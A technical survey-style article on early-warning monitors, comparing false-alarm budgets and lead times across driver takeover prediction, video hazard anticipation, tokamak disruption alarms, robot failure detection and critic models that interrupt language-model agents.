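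$$R(b,\ell)=\frac{\text{events with an alarm at least } \ell \text{ ahead}}{\text{all events}}$$

This is a detection rate that treats a late alarm as a miss and gives no credit for lead beyond $\ell$.

### Takeovers at one false alarm per hour

*BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports results for driving in this form. The recordings come from cars with Level 2 automation, which steers and controls speed while the driver remains responsible and must keep watching the road. The benchmark covers 162.1 hours of everyday driving by 150 people. It contains 1,800 handovers, in which the driver switches the automation on, and 1,793 takeovers, in which control returns to the driver. Every half second, a model receives the last five seconds of data and estimates the probability of a transition within the next three seconds. A takeover is not a violation, and many are routine, but the measurement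 works the same way.

Wang and colleagues divide the driving without transitions into three-second bins and count each bin with an alarm as one false alarm, so an alarm that stays on for nine seconds counts as about three. The takeover test covers 16.1 hours of driving, so a budget of one false alarm per hour allows about 16.

| What the model predicts | Detected at 0.5 per hour | at 1 per hour | at 2 per hour | Median lead at 1 per hour |
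|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handover, from vehicle signals | 3.2% | 3.7% | 4.6% | 2.0 s |
| Handover, with video added | 4.1% | 7.3% | 11.5% | 2.0 s |
| Takeover, from vehicle signals and driver input | 26.7% | 28.1% | 29.5% | 3.0 s |
| Takeover, without driver input but with driver posture | 1.1% | 2.2% | 2.2% | 2.25 s |

The most successful takeover model uses driver input. At one false alarm per hour, it detects 28.1% of takeovers, or 61 of the 217 in the test set. It detects 27.7% at least one second ahead, 24.0% at least two seconds ahead and 12.4% at least three seconds ahead. Requiring one second of lead time excludes only one of the 61 detected takeovers, while requiring three seconds excludes more than half.

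The median lead of 3.0 seconds does not show this drop. Wang and colleagues credit only alarms in the last three seconds before a transition, so no lead can be longer, and many are at the limit. The median therefore mostly reflects the length of the scoring window. (Only 27 of the 61 takeovers meet the three-second test, so the exact median must be slightly below 3 seconds and rounded up.)

### Drivers who had already begun to act

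A driver usually ends the automation by braking, accelerating or steering, and the most successful model receives the pedal and steering-wheel signals. The model can therefore score well by recognising a takeover that has already begun but has not yet switched the automation off.

To separate this from real anticipation, Wang and colleagues removed six channels of driver input and kept only stretches of data that end at least one second before the driver's first action. This left 92 of the 217 test takeovers. The loss of the other 125 suggests that in most of them the driver was already pressing a pedal or steering more than two seconds before the automation disengaged. If so, many of the two- and three-second warnings came after the driver had decided to take over.

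Without driver input, a model that uses only vehicle signals detects none of the 92 takeovers at one false alarm per hour. With the driver's posture added from the cabin camera, it detects two, and the median lead of 2.25 seconds is the midpoint between their leads. Removing the driver input therefore eliminates nearly all the detections, but a comparison of the medians alone would show only that the warning is three quarters of a second shorter.

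Wang and colleagues also compare the models by the area under the precision–recall curve, which averages precision over all detection rates. Random guessing scores about the base rate. With driver input, the vehicle-signal model scores 0.478 against a base rate of 0.120. Under the stricter test, it scores 0.056 against a base rate of 0.035. The score falls from 0.067 when the data must end half a second before the driver's action to 0.030 when the data must end two seconds before.

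They tried video, larger networks and longer histories of up to 60 seconds, and all scored between 0.033 and 0.070. They conclude that the recorded signals contain little information about upcoming takeovers, and suggest measuring gaze or physiology instead. The test set is small, but scores were only slightly better on a separate set of 160 takeovers (0.075 to 0.102, against a base rate of 0.039), even though they had used that set to tune the models.

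### One threshold, two false-alarm rates

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied a narrower situation, in which an assisted car closes in on the vehicle ahead. They analysed 1,887 such episodes in which the driver had not touched the controls in the three seconds before the gap began to close. In 308 of them, the automation disengaged within the next three seconds.

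The model estimates the risk of disengagement every quarter of a second from the car's speed, the gap and how fast the gap is closing. It also compares the car's approach with a model of human braking, and raises the estimated risk if the car closes in faster, relative to the remaining gap, than a typical driver would have allowed. This comparison adds little predictive power. Given one interval with a disengagement and one without, the model ranks the first as riskier with probability 0.765, up from 0.756 without the comparison.

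They set three thresholds on episodes from the training drivers and tested them on other drivers:

| Target | Episodes with a false alarm | Disengagements detected | Detected at least 1 s early | Median lead when detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.3% | 33.1% | 19.8% | 1.00 s |
| 5% | 5.3% | 48.0% | 29.2% | 1.25 s |
| 10% | 11.6% | 57.8% | 38.3% | 1.25 s |

Moving from the strictest threshold to the loosest nearly doubles the share of disengagements with at least a second of warning, but raises the median lead by only a quarter of a second. A looser threshold makes some alarms earlier, but the monitor also detects events it previously missed, many of them only at the last moment, which keeps the median low.

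A one-second warning may be more useful here than it sounds, because the danger often continues after the automation disengages. In takeovers with braking, the average time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. An alarm one second before disengagement would therefore come roughly 2.2 seconds before that minimum, although this figure is based on an average curve and individual cases will differ.

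Wang and Zhou also tried a threshold meant to give false alarms in 5% of the quarter-second intervals. In the test, it detected 57.1% of disengagements and gave false alarms in 5.3% of intervals, but 10.0% of episodes had at least one. The 5% threshold in the table detected 48.0% of disengagements, and its false-alarm rate of 5.3% is counted by episode. The two 5.3% rates are therefore not comparable. The per-interval threshold detected nine percentage points more disengagements, but it gave false alarms in nearly twice as many episodes.

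Episodes averaged nine intervals, so independent errors would have produced a false alarm in about 39% of episodes. The errors must instead cluster heavily in a few of them.

Neither percentage is a rate per hour of driving. False alarms in 2.3% of such approaches would mean about 0.7 per hour for a driver who met 30 approaches in an hour, and 2.3 per hour for one who met 100. Wang and Zhou sampled episodes rather than monitoring whole journeys, so their 33.1% cannot be compared with the 28.1% that the *BATON* model detects at one false alarm per hour.

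### Why a stricter budget shortens the lead

The theory of quickest change detection explains why fewer false alarms usually mean later warnings. It deals with a stream of readings whose statistical behaviour changes at an unknown moment, for example when a machine part starts to fail. The monitor should raise an alarm soon after the change but seldom before it.

The statistician E. S. Page proposed the standard rule in 1954. The monitor keeps a running score $S_t$. Each new reading $x_t$ adds the logarithm of how much likelier that reading is after the change than before it, and the score never falls below zero:

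$$S_t=\max\left(0,\; S_{t-1}+\ln\frac{p_{\text{after}}(x_t)}{p_{\text{before}}(x_t)}\right)$$

The alarm sounds when the score reaches a threshold $h$. Before the change, the readings lower the score on average, so only a run of unusual readings can raise it to $h$. Such runs become exponentially rarer as $h$ rises, and the mean time between false alarms is at least $e^h$ steps. After the change, the score rises by an average of $I$ per step, where $I$ is the information, in nats (natural-logarithm units), that each reading gives about the change. The score therefore reaches the threshold in about $h/I$ steps.

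To allow one false alarm per $\gamma$ steps, the designer can set $h=\ln\gamma$. If the first signs appear $W$ steps before the violation, the average lead is roughly

$$L\approx W-\frac{\ln\gamma}{I}$$

Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that when false alarms are rare, no rule with the same false-alarm frequency can have a much shorter worst-case delay than this.

Suppose the signs begin 15 steps before the violation. The table gives the average lead for two amounts of information per step.

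| Budget | Lead at 0.5 nats per step | Lead at 1 nat per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 false alarm per 100 steps | 5.8 steps | 10.4 steps |
| 1 per 1,000 steps | 1.2 steps | 8.1 steps |
| 1 per 10,000 steps | −3.4 steps | 5.8 steps |

At 0.5 nats of information per step, each tenfold cut in false alarms shortens the lead by 4.6 steps. If the limit is stricter than about one false alarm per 1,800 steps, the average alarm comes after the violation. Doubling the information per step halves the delay, so a better sensor can offset the delay from a stricter limit.

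The formula assumes that the change is abrupt, that the readings are independent and that the designer knows how they behave before and after it. Real warning signs often start faint and grow stronger, so the early steps add little to the score and the alarm comes later than the formula predicts. The lead is also an average, and when it is 1.2 steps, many alarms will come too late.

The formula may also explain the *BATON* results. A foot on the brake is strong evidence of a coming takeover, so the detection delay is short even under a strict false-alarm budget. Cutting the budget from 2 false alarms per hour to 0.5 makes the model miss only about six more of the 217 takeovers. Where the signals contain almost no such evidence, $I$ is close to zero and the delay becomes longer than any useful window. A looser budget then mostly adds alarms at arbitrary moments.

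### Warnings before there is anything to see

A monitor that alarms constantly would meet any minimum lead time, so *PaSBench-Video* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) also sets an earliest time at which a warning counts. The researchers tested 13 multimodal models (language models that also accept images or video) on 481 videos that end in an accident and 259 safe ones. The videos come from dashboard, home and surveillance cameras, with computer-generated scenes for healthcare and industry.

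For each accident video, annotators marked the first frame in which the danger is visible and the frame in which the accident begins. Every 0.3 seconds of video, the model receives the latest three seconds and a summary of what came before, and decides whether to warn. Its first warning is valid if it comes after the danger becomes visible and at least one second before the accident.

Across the 13 models, the share of accident videos with a valid first warning was between 9% and 31%. The more sensitive models missed fewer accidents, but most of their extra warnings came before the danger was visible. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro warned at least a second before the accident in 93.6% of the videos, but its first warning was valid in only 30.8%. The first warning was both valid and about the right hazard in 20.0%, the best result of any model. On the driving videos, its first warning came too early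 90% of the time.

Some of these early warnings may have been reasonable. When the annotators were unsure when the danger became visible, they chose the later frame. Zhao and colleagues meant this to protect sensible warnings, but it shortens the valid window, so some sensible early warnings count as premature.

Results on the safe videos suggest that the labels are not the main problem. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 raised at least one alarm on 81.9% of the safe driving clips, with an average of 38.9 warnings per clip. The clips last 36 seconds on average, so 100 clips make an hour of driving. Counting all the warnings in a clip as one false alarm still gives about 82 per hour, compared with the budget of one or two per hour in *BATON*.

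The same model did much better on videos from homes and surveillance cameras. Its first warning was valid in 56.2% of the accident videos, and it raised an alarm on 22.7% of the safe ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that dangers in these scenes, such as open flames, look unusual, while traffic just before a crash looks much like ordinary traffic. This explanation fits the results, but they did not test it directly.

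First warnings that came after the danger became visible and before the accident had a median lead of 1.7 seconds, and 35.1% of them came less than a second before the accident. The danger was visible for a median of only 3.0 seconds, or 2.2 seconds in the driving videos, so even a perfect monitor could not have given much more warning. The two most sensitive models had median leads above 3 seconds. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to chance, because a model that warns very often will sometimes do so early in a long period of danger.

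These leads also leave out the time the model takes to answer, because the test in effect pauses the video for each decision. In May 2026, the fastest of the 13 models took a median of 3.5 seconds per decision. With that delay, a warning with a lead of 1.7 seconds would arrive 1.8 seconds after the accident on a live camera.

### A deadline of 40 milliseconds

In nuclear fusion research, the minimum lead time depends on how quickly the protective equipment can act. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a very hot, electrically charged gas. In a disruption, the machine suddenly loses control of the plasma, which releases its heat and electric current into the surrounding structure and can damage it. Koshizuka and Yaguchi (2026), in *Horizon-Aware Early Event Prediction for Tokamak Disruption Alarms*, require a warning at least 40 milliseconds before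 a disruption, because the protection system planned for ITER, a large tokamak under construction in France, needs at least that long to act.

The scoring rule allows each disruption at most one correct alarm, which must meet the deadline, and counts every late or repeated alarm as false. If a monitor raises separate alarms 200, 90 and 20 milliseconds before a disruption, it gets one correct alarm and two false ones. If it raises only the alarm at 20 milliseconds, which is too late, it gets a missed disruption and a false alarm, so a late warning scores worse than no warning. This makes sense if a late alarm triggers a response that can no longer help. The rule is harsh on repeated alarms, because an operator who has already acted on the first would lose little from the second.

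Koshizuka and Yaguchi used recordings from three tokamaks, Alcator C-Mod and DIII-D in the United States and EAST in China. They set each threshold on a separate group of recordings so that about 1% of normal plasma runs would have a false alarm. Over 24 hours of normal operation, that rate equals about 126 false alarms on EAST, 220 on DIII-D and 1,300 on C-Mod. A day of plasma time contains many thousands of runs because their average length ranges from about 0.7 seconds on C-Mod to about 7 seconds on EAST.

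| Tokamak | Best method | Ranking score at 40 ms | F1 at 40 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-Mod | Random forest | 0.722 | 0.308 |
| DIII-D | Network with smoothed labels | 0.819 | 0.384 |
| EAST | Network with smoothed labels | 0.975 | 0.781 |

The ranking score is again the area under the precision–recall curve, calculated only from information available to the monitor by the deadline. It measures how well the risk estimates separate disruptive runs from normal ones, without depending on a single threshold. F1 measures the alarms at the threshold chosen in advance, and on C-Mod and DIII-D it is much lower than the ranking score.

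Part of the difference arises because a strict threshold is hard to set from few examples. On DIII-D, three versions of the same network that differed only in their random starting point had F1 scores of 0.098, 0.441 and 0.613, while their ranking scores ranged only from 0.773 to 0.865. The group of recordings used to set the threshold contained 664 normal runs, and 1% of those is about seven, so a few unusual runs can move the threshold a long way. When Koshizuka and Yaguchi redrew this group at random and kept the networks fixed, the average F1 ranged from about 0.29 to 0.53.

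The monitor with the longest warnings was a network that learned only whether a run would end in a disruption, not when. Its successful alarms on DIII-D and EAST came a median of more than a second before the disruption, at least 25 times the required lead. But it was not the best monitor. Its risk estimates also often rose early in normal runs, which caused false alarms.

The smoothed labels in the table give the network more information about timing. Ordinary labels mark every moment within a fixed period before a disruption as dangerous and every earlier moment as safe, while smoothed labels fall gradually from one to zero as the time to the disruption increases. On DIII-D, smoothing raised F1 from 0.132, with an abrupt boundary at 120 milliseconds, to 0.384. In the best settings, the labels reached back 120 to 360 milliseconds, several times further than the deadline.

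Some responses need more than 40 milliseconds. A controlled shutdown of the plasma can sometimes avoid a disruption, but it takes considerably longer than triggering the protection system. When Koshizuka and Yaguchi moved the deadline to 300 milliseconds, the ranking score of the smoothed-label network fell to 0.50 or less on all three machines. Some of the fall occurred because most of the versions they tested had learned from labels that reached back less than 300 milliseconds, but the version whose labels reached back 360 milliseconds also scored no better than 0.50.

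## Robot failure monitors and the false-alarm rate at which stopping pays

In the tokamak tests, the deadline was 40 milliseconds for every disruption, because the same protective equipment responded to every alarm. A robot's deadline varies from run to run. When an arm carries a box on a tray, the last moment when stopping helps depends on how fast the arm is moving and how far the box has slid. The deadline also depends on what the robot can do besides stop.

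The only way to find out whether a robot monitor warns in time is to intervene at different moments and see what happens. *FailureSpot* (2026) uses an easier test, inferring that its alarms enable "timely intervention" because they come before the average start of a failure. But a robot may be beyond help before the failure becomes visible, or still recoverable long afterwards.

### Finding the deadline by trial

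In *PREFAIL*, Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (2026) studied a robot arm that moves a loose object on a flat tray at top speed. The run fails if the object falls off. An early emergency stop prevents the fall, but after a certain point the object falls even if the arm stops. They found that point by binary search. They replayed a failed run and stopped the arm halfway to the fall. If the object stayed on the tray, they tried a later stop, and if it fell, an earlier one. The search ended at a time step where stopping worked and stopping one step later did not. They ran this search in simulation and on a real arm, which had to repeat the movement for every trial.

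They score an alarm after the deadline as a false positive, as in the tokamak tests. They also penalise alarms that come long before the deadline, because stopping needlessly early wastes working time. Their timeliness ratio is the time of the alarm divided by the deadline, and the ideal score is 1. An alarm at 0.6 seconds with a deadline of 0.8 seconds scores 0.75.

On the real arm, one version of their monitor had a detection rate of 98.5%, a precision of 94.4% and a timeliness ratio of 0.93. If the deadline is one second into the movement, that ratio leaves only 0.07 seconds, or about two camera frames, and the monitor's computing time has to fit into that.

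One demonstration used the predicted risk to slow the arm down instead of stopping it. At full speed, the arm would have dropped its load about 0.86 seconds into a 1.2-second movement. With the monitor, it finished safely in 1.3 seconds, while moving slowly from the start would have taken at least 1.8 seconds. A false alarm in such a system delays the movement by only a fraction of a second, so the operator can tolerate many of them.

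How early an alarm must come depends on the intervention. *CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) monitored simulated household robots controlled by a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The model plans 50 actions at a time, about five seconds of movement, and carries them out without using new images. If a cup slips from the gripper at step 15, the robot acts as if it were still holding the cup until step 50. The monitor predicts what the cameras should show after each action and raises an alarm when the actual images differ too much. The model then replans the remaining actions, which takes about 0.3 seconds.

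Liu and her co-authors define an irreversibility time, the earliest time after which none of the repairs they tested can restore success. An alarm counts as timely if it comes after the disturbance begins and early enough for the new plan to be ready before the irreversibility time. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 5% of successful runs, the monitor gave timely alarms for 77.9% of failures. The typical lead was 13.2 steps, or 1.3 seconds, after subtracting the time needed to rewrite the plan. A version that predicted the images without knowing the planned actions gave timely alarms for 48.6% of failures, with a typical lead of 6.1 steps.

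A single rewrite saved only 16.9% of the disturbed runs that would otherwise have failed, and it caused 2.8% of those that would have succeeded to fail. An alarm may count as timely even when a repair would rarely work, because the definition of irreversibility sets no minimum chance of success.

The success rate on disturbed runs fell from 55.8% when the rewrite was instant to 47.6% with a delay of 0.3 seconds and 31.4% with a delay of one second. Ignoring the alarm and waiting for the next scheduled plan gave 34.0%, so responding after a full second was slightly worse than not responding.

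### Restarting a failed run from earlier moments

In *RESCUE*, researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, tried interventions at regular points throughout each attempt at a task and estimated how often each intervention would work. They used two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on LIBERO-Plus, a set of simulated manipulation tasks with added disturbances such as sensor noise. Each model made 481 attempts. An attempt fails if the robot has not finished within 220 steps.

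The simulator saved the complete state of the robot and its controlling model every 8 steps for OpenVLA-OFT and every 10 steps for π0.5. From each saved state, the researchers tried both letting the robot continue and running a fixed recovery script. In the script, the robot froze, lowered its arm and let go if it seemed to be holding something, pulled back, waited, and returned control to the model. The script took 20 or 30 steps, which counted toward the 220-step limit.

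They repeated each trial four times with small random changes to the arm's movements, and up to 16 times where the result was close. From the share of successful trials, they estimated $Q(s_t,a)$, the probability that intervention $a$ leads to success from the saved state $s_t$. They used the lower quartile of the plausible values, so after two successes out of four the estimate is below 50%.

The recoverability horizon is the last saved moment at which at least one available intervention has a stated chance $\tau$ of success:

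$$t_{\text{rec}}=\max\big\{t:\ \max_{a} Q(s_t,a)\ \ge\ \tau\big\}$$

The main results use $\tau=0.5$. A failure has no horizon if an intervention's chance of success never reaches $\tau$, although intervening might still have prevented the failure. With $\tau=0.3$, four more of OpenVLA-OFT's failures have a horizon if the robot simply continues.

In 14 of OpenVLA-OFT's 66 failures, there was a saved moment from which the robot had at least an estimated 50% chance of recovering if it continued. Making the recovery script available as well raised the count to 34 and moved the median horizon from step 44 to step 64 of 220. In the other 32 failures, neither continuing nor using the script reached an estimated 50% chance at any saved moment.

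The script did not help every robot. The researchers also tested OpenVLA-OFT on simpler tasks after weakening it with random errors in its movements.

| Robot | Failures | Recoverable by continuing | Recoverable by the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| π0.5 | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, moderate errors | 51 | 50 | 43 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, larger errors | 87 | 51 | 41 |

For the weakened robots, continuing was the better choice. This may be because random errors had caused many of these failures, so trying again from the same position often worked, while the script used up time. The same alarm could therefore be early enough for one response but too late for another.

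A failure may count as "recoverable by continuing" only because of random changes between trials. When the researchers removed those changes from OpenVLA-OFT's trials, continuing never succeeded in the 61 failures that they could replay exactly, because the robot repeated its original mistake. With the recovery script, 31 of those failures still had a recoverable moment.

A failing robot can also become recoverable again after a period when it wasn't. When the researchers re-tested 20 failures with 32 trials at every saved moment, the recovery script's chance of success fell and later rose again in 8 of them. A robot might be in a bad position at step 40 and a better one at step 56. Shangguan and colleagues used binary search, which assumes that once stopping fails to help, it never helps again. That is plausible for a box sliding off a tray, but the same search could find the wrong deadline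 in a longer task.

All of this depends on restoring the exact state of the robot and its surroundings. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) notes that only a simulator can do that for arbitrary states. Shangguan and colleagues could use a real arm because their task was a short movement that the arm could repeat from the beginning.

### Late alarms and random alarms

The simplest monitor in *RESCUE* measures the time since the robot's hand last moved more than a centimetre between checks. On OpenVLA-OFT's failures, this monitor's alarms came at step 133 on average, long after the median horizon. The other monitors check for jerky commands, disagreement between several plans drawn from the same model, or warning signs in the model's internal activity. Among failures with both an alarm and a horizon, every monitor raised most of its alarms after the horizon when continuing was the only option.

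On the main OpenVLA-OFT data, the monitor that reads internal activity was no better or worse than random alarms at raising an alarm before the horizon. An alarm at a uniformly random step came after the horizon in about 73% of OpenVLA-OFT's recoverable failures, because the horizon comes early. If it falls at step 44 of 220, for example, 80% of the run remains, so a random alarm has an 80% chance of being late.

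A high share of late alarms therefore shows that the alarms seldom give the robot a good chance of saving the current attempt, but not that the monitor is worse than chance. A late alarm can still be useful, because stopping a hopeless attempt saves the time that the robot would have spent on it.

### The break-even false-alarm rate

To test whether that saving is worth the false alarms, the CSIRO researchers assume that every alarm stops the attempt, someone resets the scene, and the robot starts again. They measure all losses in resets. The time taken by a successful attempt of median length counts as 0.1 resets, so for OpenVLA-OFT, where the median is 97 steps, each step counts as $c_t = 0.1/97 \approx 0.00103$ resets.

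Suppose a share $p$ of attempts would fail, and the monitor raises an alarm on a share $d$ of those. A failed attempt lasts $T_f$ steps, and the alarm comes at step $t_d$ on average. Stopping early saves $T_f-t_d$ steps. It does not save the reset, because the robot needs one after a failure anyway. The average saving per attempt is

$$p\,d\,c_t\,(T_f-t_d)$$

Now take the share $1-p$ of attempts that would succeed, and let $f$ be the false-alarm rate. A false alarm at step $t_{\text{fa}}$ throws away an attempt that would have finished at step $T_s$. The operator pays for a reset, but the robot does not spend the remaining $T_s-t_{\text{fa}}$ steps on that attempt. The net cost so far is

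$$\Delta = 1 + c_t\,(t_{\text{fa}}-T_s)$$

The task is still unfinished, so the robot has to start over. Completing it from a fresh start costs $C_{\text{never}}$ on average if nobody intervenes, including any failed attempts and resets along the way. The average loss per attempt from false alarms is therefore

$$(1-p)\,f\,(\Delta+C_{\text{never}})$$

Setting the loss equal to the saving gives the break-even false-alarm rate:

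$$f^*=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{d\,c_t\,(T_f-t_d)}{\Delta+C_{\text{never}}}$$

If the actual false-alarm rate is below $f^*$, stopping on alarms is cheaper than ignoring them. An operator can calculate every term from ordinary records of past runs, without restoring any saved states, once the price of a step is set. The researchers did so for the monitor that tracks the robot's hand:

| Quantity | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
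|---|---|---|
| $p$, share of attempts that fail | 13.72% | 11.43% |
| $d$, detection rate | 87.9% | 51.9% |
| $T_f$, length of a failed attempt | 220 steps | 220 steps |
| $t_d$, mean alarm time in failed attempts | 133.0 steps | 129.3 steps |
| $t_{\text{fa}}$, mean time of a false alarm | 61.9 steps | 62.7 steps |
| $T_s$, natural length of the attempts with false alarms | 116.0 steps | 128.9 steps |
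| $c_t$, cost of a step | 0.00103 resets | 0.00089 resets |
| $C_{\text{never}}$, cost per completed task | 0.297 resets | 0.255 resets |
| $f^*$, break-even false-alarm rate | 1.01% | 0.45% |
| Actual false-alarm rate | 7.25% | 7.04% |

For OpenVLA-OFT, $\Delta$ is $1-0.00103\times 54.1\approx 0.944$, and the formula gives

$$f^*=\frac{0.1372}{0.8628}\cdot\frac{0.879\times 0.00103\times 87}{0.944+0.297}\approx 1.01\%$$

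The researchers used separate data to choose a threshold that would give false alarms on 5% of successful attempts. The rate rose to 7.25% on new attempts, but even 5% would have been about five times too high for stopping to be worthwhile.

The reason is that a correct alarm saves 87 steps, equivalent to 0.09 resets, while a false alarm loses the equivalent of 1.24 resets. The monitor needs about 14 correct alarms to offset one false alarm, a precision of 93%. In 1,000 attempts, it raises about 121 correct alarms and 63 false ones, a precision of 66%. The correct alarms save about 11 resets, and the false ones lose about 78.

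Acting on the alarms increased the combined resets and time per completed task by the equivalent of 0.0835 resets (95% interval 0.029 to 0.139), or 28%. The result did not depend much on how the researchers weighted time. When they counted a typical successful attempt as half a reset instead of a tenth, acting on the alarms still added the equivalent of 0.0551 resets per task.

### What an earlier alarm would save

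A longer lead time changes only $t_d$ in the formula. If the mean alarm on OpenVLA-OFT's failures came at step 50 instead of step 133, with everything else unchanged, the break-even rate would rise from 1.01% to about 2.0%. An alarm at the first step would raise it to about 2.6%, so no lead time could make the monitor worthwhile with false alarms on 7.25% of successful attempts.

Better detection alone would not make stopping worthwhile either. Even if a detector recognised every failing attempt at step 0, its false-alarm rate could be no higher than 2.78% to 3.32% for OpenVLA-OFT and 2.02% to 2.39% for π0.5. The ranges reflect different assumptions about when the false alarms come and how long the interrupted attempts would have lasted.

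A false-alarm rate below this ceiling does not guarantee a benefit. On π0.5, the monitor that compares several plans had a false-alarm rate of 2.3%, below the break-even rate for a perfect detector, but it still seemed to add slightly to the cost of each task. Its own break-even rate was lower than a perfect detector's because it missed some failures and caught others late.

The base rate of failure, $p$, matters more than the lead time here, because $p/(1-p)$ multiplies the whole expression. On a weakened robot that failed in 34% of attempts, the monitor that reads internal activity reduced the average loss per task by 0.043 resets. It beat doing nothing in three of six tests on weakened robots. A monitor may therefore be worth using while a robot is unreliable, but not after the robot improves.

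Using the recovery script instead of a full reset also cut the added cost by a factor of 3 to 13, depending on the monitor. Even so, no monitor was clearly better than doing nothing on the two unweakened robots. When the researchers chose thresholds to minimise cost, five of the eight combinations of monitor and intervention raised no alarms on new data.

### Good scores for monitors that cost more than they save

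Researchers usually choose monitors by scores that ignore these costs. One of the more careful scores, from *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026), combines accuracy and earliness in a single number. For each failed run, the paper records the fraction of the run that had passed at the first alarm. A missed failure counts as 1, as if the alarm had come at the end of the run. The paper averages these values over all failed runs at each useful threshold and plots the averages against precision. The score is the area under this curve, and lower is better.

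The score can distinguish between monitors with similar accuracy. On a task with cups, two monitors had areas under the precision–recall curve of 0.98 and 0.97. Their combined scores differed more, at 0.42 and 0.28, because the second monitor warned much earlier. The score also doesn't require anyone to mark the exact moment of failure, which is hard to define when a robot can retry a step it got wrong.

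But an earlier alarm improves the score even when the extra warning time is of no use. For example, moving an alarm from 80% to 60% of the way through a run improves the score even if the robot was already beyond recovery at 30%. Precision accounts for how many alarms are false, but not for how much harm each false alarm does.

*RESCUE* compares this score and four others with the cost of acting on alarms. Three of the four measure how well a monitor ranks failed attempts above successful ones, using either the whole run or only an early part of it. The fourth is the share of alarms raised no later than the recoverability horizon. The researchers applied all five scores to 15 combinations of monitor and data set. They counted a result as favourable only if its 95% interval lay entirely on the good side of a reference value.

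The detection and timing scores were favourable in 61 of 75 cases. On cost, none of the 15 combinations was clearly better than never intervening. The 75 cases overlap heavily, so they are not independent evidence, but the contrast is still large.

Five of the 15 combinations beat random alarms at the same frequency, but that is a low bar. The researchers built a deliberately bad monitor by reversing the scores of the one that tracks the robot's hand, and even that monitor beat random alarms on all four data sets.

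Some of the favourable scores reflect the length of the runs. Every failed run lasts the full 220 steps, while successful runs end sooner, so a program that only counts steps can separate the two perfectly by the end. On a ranking score where 0.5 is chance, the monitor that tracks the robot's hand scored 0.979 over whole runs but 0.637 over the early part alone.

A plain timer was also a better stopping rule. Stopping every OpenVLA-OFT attempt that reached step 168 added only 0.0038 resets per task, which is compatible with zero. The timer uses no sensors and rarely interrupts an attempt that would have succeeded, but it stops failing attempts later, only 52 steps before the time limit compared with an average of 87 for the monitor that tracks the robot's hand.

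### When a failure does damage

All 262 failures in the CSIRO data are timeouts in which nothing breaks, so stopping early can save only time. An entire failed attempt by OpenVLA-OFT takes only 0.23 times as long as a reset. The data do not cover robots that drop glassware or hit people, where stopping early could prevent damage or injury.

The formula extends easily to such failures, although the paper does not do this. Let each failure cause a harm of $H$ resets, and suppose that a stop always prevents it. A correct alarm then saves $H$ in addition to the time. The cost of completing a task without a monitor also rises, because each completed task comes with $p/(1-p)$ failures on average. The break-even rate becomes

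$$f^*=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{d\,\big[c_t\,(T_f-t_d)+H\big]}{\Delta+C_{\text{never}}+\dfrac{p\,H}{1-p}}$$

With the OpenVLA-OFT figures, this gives:

| Harm per failure, in resets | Break-even false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.6 | 7.2% |
| 1 | 10.9% |
| 10 | 49.8% |

The conclusion that stopping on this monitor's alarms is a net loss assumes that failures waste only time. If each failure also does harm equivalent to about 0.6 resets, stopping breaks even. If the harm is equivalent to a full reset, stopping is clearly worthwhile.

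As the harm from a failure grows, the break-even false-alarm rate approaches the detection rate, 87.9%. It cannot go higher because every false alarm leads to a new attempt, which may also fail and do damage. When failures are very harmful, a monitor is worth using if it stops a larger share of failing attempts than of those that would have succeeded.

Harm also changes the value of lead time. At a harm of 1 reset, moving the mean alarm from step 133 to step 50 raises the break-even rate only from 10.9% to 11.7%, provided both alarms prevent the harm. The formula assumes that every correct alarm does, but if the robot drops the glass at step 90, an alarm at step 133 still saves some time but is too late to prevent the drop.

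Suppose only a share $s$ of the correct alarms come early enough to prevent the harm, so $sH$ replaces $H$ in the numerator. At a false-alarm rate of 7.25% and a harm equal to 1 reset, the monitor breaks even if $s$ is about 64%. At a harm equal to 10 resets, 14% is enough.

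## Language-model agents interrupted by an accurate critic

In the robot experiments, a false alarm meant a reset and a fresh attempt, so it did about the same harm each time. A language-model agent usually keeps working after an alarm, so the harm depends on how the agent reacts. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a critic, a small language model that estimates at each step whether the agent will fail. Given one step from a failing run and one from a successful run, the critic rated the step from the failing run as riskier with probability 0.94. Yet letting it interrupt the agents lowered one agent's success rate on a set of questions by about 26 percentage points.

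### Recoveries and disruptions

Vasudev and colleagues ran the same tasks with and without the critic and sorted them by outcome:

| | Fails with the critic | Succeeds with the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Fails without the critic | $A$ | $C$ (recoveries) |
| Succeeds without the critic | $B$ (disruptions) | $D$ |

For $N$ tasks, the failure rate without the critic is $p=(A+C)/N$. The recovery rate $r=C/(A+C)$ is the share of failures that the critic turns into successes, and the disruption rate $d=B/(B+D)$ is the share of successes that it turns into failures. The success rate changes by

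$$\frac{C-B}{N}=p\,r-(1-p)\,d$$

This is positive when $p\,r>(1-p)\,d$. Moving the terms with $p$ to one side gives $p\,(r+d)>d$, so the critic helps only if

$$p>\frac{d}{r+d}$$

The false-alarm rate affects the result through the disruption rate, $d$. If a critic raises a false alarm on 20% of the good runs and half of those runs then fail, $d$ is 10%. The disruption rate falls if the critic raises fewer false alarms or the agent copes better with them.

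Vasudev and colleagues tested the condition in a pilot with 50 tasks from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. The agent, Qwen-3-8B, failed about 89% of them without the critic. With $r$ at about 12% and $d$ at about 56%, the threshold is $0.56/0.68\approx 82\%$, which is below the agent's failure rate, so the critic should help. The formula gives a gain of 4.7 percentage points, which matches the pilot's result. The critic spoiled more than half of the runs that would have succeeded, but there were so few of these that recoveries outnumbered disruptions.

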